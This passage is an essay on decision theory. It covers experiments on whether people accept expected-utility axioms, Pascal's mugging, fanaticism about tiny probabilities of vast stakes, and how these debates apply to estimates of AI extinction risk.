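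The experimenters concluded that Allais was right and that breaking the axiom can be reasonable. They noted that 31 people moved from respecting the axiom to Allais's pattern and only 16 moved the other way. But many more people were in a position to make the first move. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people started with Allais's pattern, so Savage's argument won over somewhere between 38% and 48% of them, while Allais's won over 36% of the people who read it. By that measure Savage's argument did at least as well. (His other 16 converts had broken the axiom in the opposite way, which hardly anyone defends.)

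Benjamin and colleagues describe several similar studies with equally mixed results. In one from 1974, participants moved slightly toward expected utility theory after reading an argument on each side. In another, from 2017, the experimenter trained people to understand three rules: independence, one based on Allais's reasoning, and one that conflicts with both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would, so independence failed about as direct a test of the understanding/acceptance principle as anyone has run on it.

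### Reconsidering without an argument

Benjamin and colleagues wanted people to notice conflicts in their own choices without hearing arguments for either side. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement and to choose between gambles that would determine how much they could spend each year from age 65. The same choice appeared in several forms. One form showed a gamble in two stages, such as a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another showed only the overall chances, such as 25%.

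The researchers thought independence was too hard to explain to a beginner, so they split it into six simpler rules. Each requires people to make the same choice in two of the forms. When a student's answers differed, the researchers displayed both on the screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change one answer, both or neither. The researchers invited 275 students back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned and repeated the whole procedure. The table shows how many of the possible violations those 237 committed.

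| Type of violation | First answers | Final answers, second session |
|---|---|---|
| All six rules together | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Choosing differently when a two-stage gamble becomes a one-stage gamble | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Choosing differently because of an option already turned down | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Preferences that run in a circle (intransitivity) | 38.1% | 5.3% |

Most of the violations disappeared, so Benjamin and colleagues regard them as mistakes. Violations of transitivity were especially likely to disappear, although more than half of the students had said beforehand that they could imagine preferring prize A to B, B to C and C to A. But the procedure made this result easier to get, because students with circular preferences could either rank the options or tick a box refusing to, and any ranking removes the circle.

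The exception in the third row is close to the point on which Savage and Allais disagreed. (The paper's introduction names a different rule, but the exception in its results is this one.) Suppose a student has turned down a safe investment and must now choose between a cautious option and a bold one. Under the rule, she should choose as she would have if she had never been offered the safe investment. Students broke this rule as often at the end as at the beginning. Someone who chooses A in the Allais case to avoid disappointment may feel something similar to what this student feels.

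Benjamin and colleagues checked whether one theory of this kind explained the violations. The theory predicts that people take more risks after giving up a sure thing, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. So the students may have thought the rejected option mattered but disagreed about how, or they may have been answering somewhat at random.

### Which do people give up, the choice or the rule?

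Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people in advance which rules they wanted to follow. Most of their 110 participants were undergraduates at Ohio State University. Colored circles stood for gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or choose for themselves. For example, someone who adopted transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C would automatically get A when the options were A and C. Participants could also adopt the reverse of each rule, which in this case would give the person C. They adopted the real rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

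Next, participants made 33 choices between gambles, many of them picked because they had led people to break these rules in earlier research. Participants who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. A computer then displayed each conflict and explained which choice would have followed the rule. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

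| Rule | Adopted it | Violations where they changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way whenever the same two gambles come up | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: a gamble chosen from three should also win against either of the others alone | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that two gambles share should not change the choice between them | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
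| Independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: choose the gamble with the better chance of beating any given sum | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both or made new choices that still broke the rule.)

Participants clearly accepted the first three rules. They accepted independence much less often, but this is weak evidence that they understood the rule and rejected it. They accepted dominance less often still, though it is hard to see why anyone would prefer a gamble that is less likely to pay more than any given sum. The three least accepted rules all involve mixtures of gambles, so many participants may not have seen how their choices broke them, even after an explanation. Some were probably also tired. In a version where people had to pay $1 to make their own choices, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

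The Allais choices most directly break the rule of branch independence. Participants changed their choices in about 12 of 22 violations of this rule and never simply dropped the rule. This fits Savage's view, but all 22 violations came from a single question.

Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence alone on 500 college-educated Americans online. This time 75% adopted independence and 25% adopted its reverse. When their choices broke independence, people changed the choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. For the reverse, the figures were 31% and 22%. So people were equally willing to change their choices to fit a rule they had adopted, whether it was independence or its reverse. The evidence that independence appeals to people therefore comes almost entirely from how many adopted it.

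The online participants also answered ten questions that tempt people into a wrong answer, which allowed a comparison like Stanovich and West's. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. Under the understanding/acceptance principle, this is slight evidence against independence if better reasoners understand the conflict better. But participants who had understood the instructions better were more likely to adopt independence to begin with, which is evidence for it. Hardman's doubts look justified here, since the principle supports opposite conclusions depending on whether people are considering the rule in general or its conflict with their own choices.

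### Recognizing a mistake or tidying up?

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. Nielsen told Caltech that if someone picks apples, telling her that she likes oranges better "sounds crazy". The argument for doubting people's first choices in these experiments is that they revised them after seeing the rule and the conflict, so the revised choices should be closer to what they want. But Nielsen and Rehbeck do not claim to have shown that violations in general are mistakes.

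The participants may have changed their choices to please the experimenter. The reversed rules are a good check on this, because the experimenter presented them in the same way and most people refused them. As a different check, Benjamin and colleagues asked students, about half of the time, to reconsider answers that already agreed with each other. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the answers that conflicted, so they did not change answers merely because someone asked about them. They may still have felt pressure to be consistent, since a student who wanted to look sensible would have changed the conflicting answers and kept the others.

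Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had changed an answer. In about 46% of replies, students said their first choice had been a mistake, and in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. They said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted in only about 1% of replies, though people don't always recognize or admit this.

Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman avoided much of the problem in an experiment that didn't mention any rule to participants. They gave people 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement with expected utility theory, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761, closing about a quarter of the gap to 1. People apparently correct some slips without anyone pointing them out.

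It is harder to tell whether students changed their answers because they recognized a mistake or because they wanted to be consistent. Suppose a student chose the safe gamble in one form of the question and the risky gamble in the other. She can remove the conflict by choosing safe twice or risky twice. If she has discovered what she really prefers, she should settle it the same way a few weeks later, but if she only wants her answers to match, she might go either way. Among students who saw the same sums of money in both sessions, 72.5% of first answers matched across the two sessions, compared with 77.7% of final answers. Reconsidering therefore brought the students somewhat closer to a stable preference, but only by about five percentage points, while the rate of conflicts within their answers fell by nearly two-thirds. Much of the new consistency may have come from wanting the answers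 to match.

The speed of people's decisions is also ambiguous. In the online experiment, participants who changed their choices to fit the independence rule took 28 seconds on average to make their first click, while those who dropped the rule took 41 seconds. The faster group may have been sure the rule was right, or they may have used it to avoid thinking about a difficult choice. One participant in the research described the choices that broke the rule as "the ones that troubled me most", and switched them all.

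### What this means for arguments about AI

People in these experiments often adopted a rule and then broke it, without noticing or without caring enough to fix the conflict. Someone who accepts expected value as a general rule but won't apply it to human extinction is doing something similar. It is fair to point out the conflict to her. If she then keeps both the rule and the exception, she is behaving like many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, who left nearly half of their conflicts with the independence axiom unresolved. Her response doesn't show whether she has a good reason for the exception, has misunderstood the rule or has lost interest.

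However, the comparison fails on the main point in dispute. The experimenters told participants the probabilities, so participants only had to decide how to choose, whereas skeptics and people concerned about AI risk disagree mostly about the probabilities themselves. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both obey every axiom of expected utility theory, so explaining the independence axiom to them would not bring their estimates closer.

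Some rules do apply to probabilities, and researchers could test them in the way Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the axioms. Suppose a skeptic gives each of the five premises of the basic argument an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. That commits her to

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

for the conclusion. If she puts the conclusion at 1%, she has contradicted herself and needs to change something. She could raise her estimate of the conclusion to 33%. She could also lower all five premises to 40%, or keep four of them at 80% and lower the fifth to about 2.4%. Each of these would make her consistent, and the contradiction alone gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

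People who are worried about AI risk can contradict themselves too. AI researchers gave a higher median estimate for a catastrophe from loss of control than for one from AI in general, but different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the two estimates. A survey could ask the same researchers both questions, point out any contradiction and let them revise either answer. Their revisions would show which estimate they trusted more. The survey would also need something like Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules, such as an equally polished but invalid argument, to show whether people were following the reasoning or only going along with the presenter.

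## Must we accept conclusions that rest on tiny probabilities of vast stakes?

A perfectly consistent person can also make absurd choices. If she multiplies values by probabilities in every choice and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be, anyone can take her money by claiming that the stakes are large enough.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but no probability that anyone could write out in a lifetime is small enough to offset the number of deaths he threatens.

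Yudkowsky's worry was partly about a formal account of reasoning in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. It takes only six characters to write "3↑↑↑↑3", so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. A human would laugh at the stranger, but a machine that followed the rule exactly might pay him. Yudkowsky had no solution, though he said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. One reader replied that the stranger might just as easily kill the people if you *did* pay. This helps only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, because the slightest difference would leave an unimaginable number of expected deaths.

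Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a chance of eternal happiness makes belief in God a good bet. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal tenfold tomorrow if he hands over his wallet now. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, but Pascal trusts the larger promise much less. So the mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal concedes a chance of one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that he will keep any promise, however generous. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, and the expected gain is

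10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

Pascal's mistake may have been to treat every promise as equally likely to be kept. When the mugger was offering money, Pascal trusted him less as the sums grew, and if he had kept lowering his trust in proportion to the promise, no promise would have tempted him. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a rule of this kind in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Hardly anyone can decide the fate of a vast number of people, so the chance that you can should shrink as the number grows. Yudkowsky later objected that the rule is too strong, since someone who followed it would still disbelieve the mugger even if the mugger tore open the sky. The rule would also make it nearly impossible to believe that people alive today could affect a very large future population, whatever the evidence.

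### What is fanaticism?

A sacrifice for a small chance of doing good can be sensible. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes Kayla, whose cough is probably an allergy but might be COVID-19. She stays away from her mother's birthday to protect her grandfather, even though she is probably disappointing her mother for nothing. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) criticizes the way people have begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes, which would include Kayla's.

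The view in dispute is more extreme, and philosophers call it fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it roughly as the view that for any good *v* and any probability *ε* above zero, however small, there is some finite prize *V* so large that a chance *ε* of *V*, with nothing otherwise, is better than *v* for certain.

Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must prefer a tiny probability *ε* of gaining *V* to a certainty of gaining *v*, whenever *V* is greater than *v*/*ε*. Wilkinson gives the example of someone choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does research that might, in the distant future, let minds run forever on an exotic form of matter. Even if the donation had only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making the difference, the research would have the higher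 expected value, provided that success would create enough happy lives. If the donor chose the research, the donation would almost certainly achieve nothing, and someone it could have saved would die of malaria.

### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows what rejecting fanaticism would involve. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years, with the probability multiplied by 0.999 again, and keeps offering trades on the same terms.

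| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent. It gives you ten times as many years and takes away a thousandth of your chance of surviving the night, so your expected years grow by a factor of 9.99. But if you accept all 50,000 trades, you will almost certainly die that night, when you could have lived another year.

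There are three ways to respond:

- You can accept the last ticket. Beckstead and Thomas call this *recklessness*, and it is nearly the same thing as fanaticism.
- You can refuse one of the trades. This is *timidity*. At some point you would rather keep your prize than accept any larger one, however enormous, at a very slightly lower probability.
- You can say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity.

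The argument doesn't depend on the numbers in the story. If you are never timid, you will always accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a large enough prize. By repeating this trade, you can bring the chance as close to zero as you like. Each ticket is better than the one before it, so by transitivity the final ticket is better than the first, and ranking them that way is reckless.

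### Can we trust our reactions to such numbers?

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because it seems crazy. Wilkinson answers that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a completely safe one. These studies show that people ignore chances they should take into account, but not that it is wrong to ignore a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

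John Broome similarly argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers, because even the best philosophers can't really grasp tens of billions of people. The finding that people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 seems to support him.

But Broome's doubt applies to timidity as well as recklessness. To judge that the 10,001st ticket is better than the 10,000th, you have to compare two lengths of life that you can't imagine. If you distrust your horror at the last ticket, you should also distrust your enthusiasm for the later trades. You can still trust your judgment of the first few trades, but those alone don't lead to recklessness.

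Beckstead and Thomas suggest another reason to give the horror less weight. In real life, someone who offers you a vast reward at tiny odds is probably deceiving you, or you have misunderstood something. People who refuse the offer in a thought experiment may be following a habit that is good in real life, even though the thought experiment rules out deception and misunderstanding.

### Arguments for fanaticism

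Because intuitions about huge numbers are so doubtful, Wilkinson relies mainly on general principles. The most important is stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a gamble with a 1/3 chance of saving one life and a 1/3 chance of saving two dominates a 1/2 chance of saving one. The gamble is more likely to save at least one life (2/3 against 1/2) and more likely to save at least two (1/3 against 0). Almost everyone agrees that a dominant option is better.

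This principle doesn't seem to settle a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number if we consider those outcomes alone. The safe option is more likely to save at least one life, and the risky option is more likely to save at least two. But your choice determines only part of the total value in the world, and you are very uncertain about the rest. For any target total, saving one life helps to reach it only if the rest of the world falls short by less than one life. If your uncertainty is very widely spread, the chance of this might be one in ten million. The risky option helps whenever the world falls short and the gamble pays off. If there is a 50% chance of falling short, it helps with a probability of one in two million, which is five times as high.

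If the risky option has a better chance of meeting each target, it dominates, even for someone who would have preferred the safe option without the uncertainty. This requires an unusual kind of uncertainty, in which extremely good and extremely bad worlds are not too improbable. The ordinary bell curve makes such worlds too improbable, but some similar curves with thicker tails don't.

Wilkinson uses this result to raise a problem for people who reject fanaticism. Suppose you are uncertain about life in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, which nothing you do can change. If your probabilities are distributed in a certain way, you must choose the risky option. But you know that if you learned exactly what happened there, you would choose the safe one, whatever you learned. So you have to make a choice that you know you would reject if you knew more. A person who accepts fanaticism avoids this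 problem because she prefers the risky option with or without that knowledge, provided the prize is large enough.

Beckstead and Thomas make a related argument that if value has an upper limit, how much good you can do today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on events in distant galaxies. *Introduction to expected value fanaticism*, an article for Utilitarianism.net, likewise warns that people who reject fanaticism may have to consider faraway planets and ancient history.

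Russell examines both arguments and finds neither persuasive. The argument about galaxies is most convincing if we accept *separability*, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we add the same distant lives to both. Russell uses a proof from earlier work by other philosophers to show that this principle fails. Suppose we flip a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if that happens on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. We then flip one extra coin. Lottery X creates one life if the extra coin lands heads, and one less than twice W's result if it lands tails. Lottery Y does the reverse.

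| | Chance of 1/2 | Chance of 1/4 | Chance of 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 lives | 4 lives | 8 lives |
| X | 1 life | 3 lives | 7 lives |
| Y | 1 life | 3 lives | 7 lives |

W dominates both X and Y, so by separability, W here and W again in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But whichever way the extra coin lands, one of X and Y creates a single life and the other creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. Together they always create twice as many lives as W, the same as two copies of W, so two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

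So either separability is false or the number of happy lives is not all that matters. Russell shows that the principle behind the Indus Valley argument also conflicts with fanaticism. One can rescue both arguments by restricting the principles to simpler cases and adding stronger assumptions, but Russell thinks every consistent view that results is very strange. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

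### What fanatics have to accept

Fanaticism has odd consequences of its own. Lottery W can produce only finite numbers of lives, but its expected number is infinite:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Someone who maximizes expected lives should therefore prefer the lottery to any particular result it could give her. She would be disappointed with whatever she won, even trillions of lives, and would gladly exchange it for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people face a version of this problem even if they don't maximize expected value.

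Beckstead and Thomas also argue that reckless people will become obsessed with infinity. Reckless people prefer even a tiny chance of some enormous finite prize to a sure finite good. The same chance of an infinite prize must be at least as good, so any chance of an infinite prize is better than any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could use their resources to build a utopia, but if they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value and continue as long as they had any doubt that it was impossible.

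It is hard to avoid recklessness merely by doubting it. Some philosophers think people should handle uncertainty about moral theories like any other uncertainty, by averaging the theories' utilities, weighted by their credence in each. But a weighted sum that includes an unlimited quantity is itself unlimited, so anyone who follows this approach and gives any credence to one reckless theory has to choose recklessly. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason to reject the approach.

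### Putting a limit on value

The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose that *x* extra years of happy life have a utility of

*u*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 100)

which rises toward 1 but never reaches it. With this formula, you would accept the devil's first five trades and stop at 100,000 years, with a 99.5% chance of getting them. The sixth trade would raise the utility of the prize from 0.9990 to 0.9999, which is not quite enough to make up for the lower chance.

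This is an attractive result, but the same formula makes your choices depend on scale in a way that Wilkinson thinks is wrong. You would take a 90% chance of two units of value over one unit for certain. But if both prizes were 1,000 times larger, you would choose the certain one, even though the odds and the ratio between the prizes are the same. This makes sense for money, since a second million is worth less to most people than the first. It is harder to defend if the units are lives, because the thousandth person's life matters as much as the first.

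Beckstead and Thomas also think that limits make people far too cautious. Suppose that 10 billion happy years would bring you very close to the limit. You can choose between two options that depend on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10¹⁰ happy years | An hour of misery |
| Second option | 10⁸⁰ happy years | An hour and one second of misery |

You are already so near the limit that the extra years can count for less than the extra second, so you would choose the first option. This is a serious drawback of this answer to the mugger, because the choice involves no tiny probabilities.

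A limit on value can even make a long shot the better choice. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia are almost sure that the past was as good as the present, but they can't rule out an unlikely conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and further benefits add almost nothing. The utopians might therefore do better to choose an action that helps a few people if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everyone if it isn't.

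### Ignoring very small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton, who has revived the idea, points out that accepting long shots pays off on average over an enormous number of tries, but we live only once and can't make that many. Wilkinson thinks this is a fair point about choices that affect only your own life. But the results of moral choices depend on what a great many people do, and if they all accept good long shots, some of the gambles will succeed.

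Nicholas Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision. Any workable rule must allow a margin of error, and since people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore those within the margin. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin too. If you may ignore anything below one in a million, you may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. (Smith seems to favor a margin that varies from one gamble to another, which would not rule out fanaticism.)

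It is also unclear what counts as a single outcome. A 50% chance of ten happy years could turn out in billions of slightly different ways, each too improbable to count. If you ignored them all, you would see nothing good in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas propose a better version called *tail discounting*, in which you arrange the outcomes from worst to best, then disregard the extremes at both ends except to break ties. This solves the problem of the ten years, but one life with a probability just above the cutoff would count for more than 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

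Whether someone ignores a risk may also depend on how they divide up their choices. If a million people each ignore an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them will cause it is about 63%. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) reports Petra Kosonen's point that tail discounting can itself lead to fanatical choices. He also reports an argument by Cibinel that people who simply ignore small probabilities can avoid fanaticism only if their preferences run in a circle.

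### Allowing either choice

Wilkinson thinks the risky option is always better once the prize is large enough, and his opponents usually think it sometimes isn't, however large the prize. Tarsney defends a view in between, on which rationality requires neither preference. He shows that a complete ban on fanatical choices conflicts with three modest principles: preferences shouldn't run in a circle, people should respect a very weak form of dominance, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. To prove that fanatical choices are *required*, he needs stronger assumptions, including that a person can rank every pair of options.

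In earlier work that Wilkinson describes, Tarsney treated stochastic dominance as a general theory of rational choice. When one option dominates, you must choose it, and otherwise you have some freedom. He argued that risky options will often dominate because we are so uncertain about how many inhabited planets there are, and therefore about how much value the universe contains. This holds for probabilities of at least one in a billion, and probably for much smaller ones. His theory therefore supports many long shots and may leave people free to refuse the most extreme ones. But it still makes your duties on Earth depend on your beliefs about other planets.

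Schwitzgebel gives a simpler answer to the devil's tickets in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He argues that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can put it aside without being irrational. Humans did without it for most of their history. This would explain why a sensible person can refuse the mugger without having a better theory. The weakness of this answer is that people can always dismiss an inconvenient calculation by saying that the tool has broken, and the tickets example doesn't show where that happens.

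### Distrusting the estimate

These answers all accept the probabilities and values in the story but change what people should do with them. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays the 2023 skeptics had to read, instead challenged the estimates themselves in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, a 2011 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Suppose you know from experience that the value of charitable projects follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone shows you a rough calculation that puts a new project at 10, and calculations of this kind have a typical error of 10. You should combine the two sources of information and give more weight to the more precise one. Precision is one divided by the square of the error, so the adjusted value is

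(0 × 1 + 10 × 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.1

A calculation this unreliable barely changes your initial estimate. Suppose your initial estimate is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone then claims a value of 100 with a typical error of 100, the adjusted value is only about 0.01. When the error grows as fast as the claim, a Pascal's mugger weakens his case by promising more.

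The adjustment also protects against what James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose 100 projects are each worth 1, and the estimates of their value are correct on average but have a typical error of 1. The best-looking project will appear to be worth about 3.5, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high. Anyone who searches for the cause with the largest expected value should likewise expect to find one that someone has overestimated.

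However, much of Karnofsky's result depends on assuming a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a project is worth 10 or more is below one in 10²³, so the person has practically ruled out enormous effects before looking at the calculation. If she instead gives a one-in-a-million chance that a project does a billion times the usual amount of good, that possibility alone adds 1,000 to its expected value, and the original problem returns. Past results can show which assumption is more realistic for ordinary charities, but nobody has a similar record for projects that might prevent human extinction.

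*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to consider that he may be wrong about his own expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

### Is AI risk a case of this kind?

The risk is not tiny by most people's estimates. The median AI researcher put it at 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 10% in its newest survey, and even the median skeptic in the 2023 debate put it at 0.12%, or about one in 830. People buy insurance against less likely events. A government deciding whether to regulate AI can take even the lowest of these estimates seriously without fanaticism.

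One person's effect on the risk is much smaller. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety for their whole careers and together remove a fifth of the risk. (This is an invented figure, and the true one could be much lower.) If the risk is 5%, they lower it to 4%, so each person lowers it by an average of one in a million. As with the research program in the first section, that comes to 8,000 lives in expectation.

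The calculation changes enormously if it includes people who could live in the future. In a 2013 paper that Tarsney quotes, Bostrom estimated that a civilization spread across the stars could support at least 10⁵² lives in digital form. He gave this number a 1% chance of being right and considered cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point:

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

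(Bostrom describes the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives. That is only 10²⁰, so he understated his own product by a factor of ten billion.)

The table shows one safety worker's expected effect for three estimates of the risk, assuming the 10,000 people remove a fifth of it. The last estimate is the one Thorstad used to hold. The "limited future" column counts lives equally up to a trillion and gives no weight to any beyond that.

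| Risk of extinction | One person's share | Lives, people alive now | Lives, limited future | Lives, Bostrom's future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 1 million | 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.12% | 1 in 42 million | About 190 | 24,000 | 2 × 10⁴² |
| 1 in 5 million | 1 in 250 billion | 0.03 | 4 | 4 × 10³⁸ |

At Wilkinson's simplified price of $2,000 a life, donating $100,000 for malaria nets would save 50 people. Someone who accepts the invented figure and either of the first two estimates can prefer AI safety to that donation while counting only people alive today. If she accepts the third estimate instead, she has to count future people too, and a limited future doesn't contain enough of them. If she counts Bostrom's future, AI safety outweighs the nets by a factor of about 10³⁷, and would still outweigh them if she had overestimated her own effect by a factor of a trillion. Her estimate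 of the risk then hardly affects the conclusion, which is why the reasoning resembles a mugging. Balfour (2021) makes the resemblance explicit in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the mugger wants a free pint and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic.

Rejecting fanaticism is not enough to rule out the last column. Fanaticism covers *every* probability above zero, so someone can reject it and still think that a chance of one in 250 billion is worth taking. To refuse that chance, she needs to know roughly how small a probability is too small.

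Tarsney points out another difficulty, which is that AI safety work differs from the standard examples, where a good outcome is almost impossible unless you gamble on it. Humanity will probably survive whatever one safety worker does, and her work moves the chance slightly, perhaps from 95% to 95.0001%. Voting is similar, because one vote slightly changes a candidate's already considerable chance of winning. Neither survival nor extinction has a tiny probability here, so a person who uses tail discounting with a cutoff of one in a million would still count the change almost in full. She would also count Bostrom's future, since he gave it a 1% chance. She would ignore extinction by AI only if she put the whole risk below her cutoff, as in the last row of the table.

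She could get a different answer by describing the outcomes as "my work makes the difference" and "my work makes no difference". The first has a probability of one in a million and might fall below her cutoff. Tarsney thinks describing them this way is a mistake, because we should care about how things turn out, not whether we caused them. His argument seems right to me, since a neutral observer of a vaccination campaign would count the lives saved without asking which nurse saved them.

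An upper limit on value works better against the last column, but only if it is low enough. With the trillion-life limit, the largest number in the table falls from 10⁴⁴ to a million, and the answer again depends on how large the risk is and how much people can reduce it. A limit so high that Bostrom's future barely reaches it changes very little.

Karnofsky's doubts are most relevant to the column for one person's share. Experts have argued about the size of the risk, but hardly anyone has evidence of how much a particular project reduces it, or even whether it does. Suppose a safety researcher has three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe, and two in a million of causing one by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. On balance, she reduces the risk by one in a million. If the second number is really four, she increases the risk by one in a million, and the larger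 the future at stake, the greater the expected harm. Tarsney mentions the possibility that history is so sensitive to small changes that every choice has substantial and almost equal chances of causing and preventing an existential catastrophe.

Rejecting fanaticism does not affect the claim that governments should work to reduce a risk of 5%, or even 0.12%. Nor does it affect the claim that one person can do a great deal of good by working on AI safety, if the risk is that large and her work really reduces it. But the claim that AI safety should come first *however small* the risk or our influence on it loses its support. A concerned person who begins with a 5% risk and, when challenged, says that one in a billion would be enough has moved from the first kind of claim to the last. A skeptic who calls the 5% argument a Pascal's mugging mistakes the first kind of claim for the last, when her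 real disagreement is with the 5%.

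## When is it reasonable to reject an argument you cannot refute?

A skeptic may follow the argument for the 5% estimate, find no mistake in it and still think the conclusion is false. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk seriously himself, defends this kind of response to clever arguments in general.

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which won him back. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Since each theory had seemed practically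 proven, he decided that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. He now believes the professors of archaeology, and if someone shows him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

Alexander thinks most people need this defense, because otherwise any smooth-talking politician or swindler could argue them into anything. But he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and is glad that some people never learn to distrust theirs. He says these people are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but are also the only ones who can notice when everyone is wrong about something.

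### How much is a flawless-looking argument worth?

Alexander calls his refusal to change his mind "the correct Bayesian action". By Bayes's rule, an argument should move you according to how much more often arguments look flawless to you when their conclusions are true than when they are false. You multiply your odds by that ratio. Someone who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, ends up here:

| How much more often true conclusions come with flawless-looking arguments | New probability |
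|---|---|
| Equally often | 1% |
| Twice as often | 2% |
| 10 times as often | 9% |
| 100 times as often | 50% |

Alexander puts himself in the first row for ancient history. Taken literally, that is too strong, because it means a claim's truth makes no difference to how good the case for it looks. A ratio slightly above one is more plausible and has almost the same practical effect.

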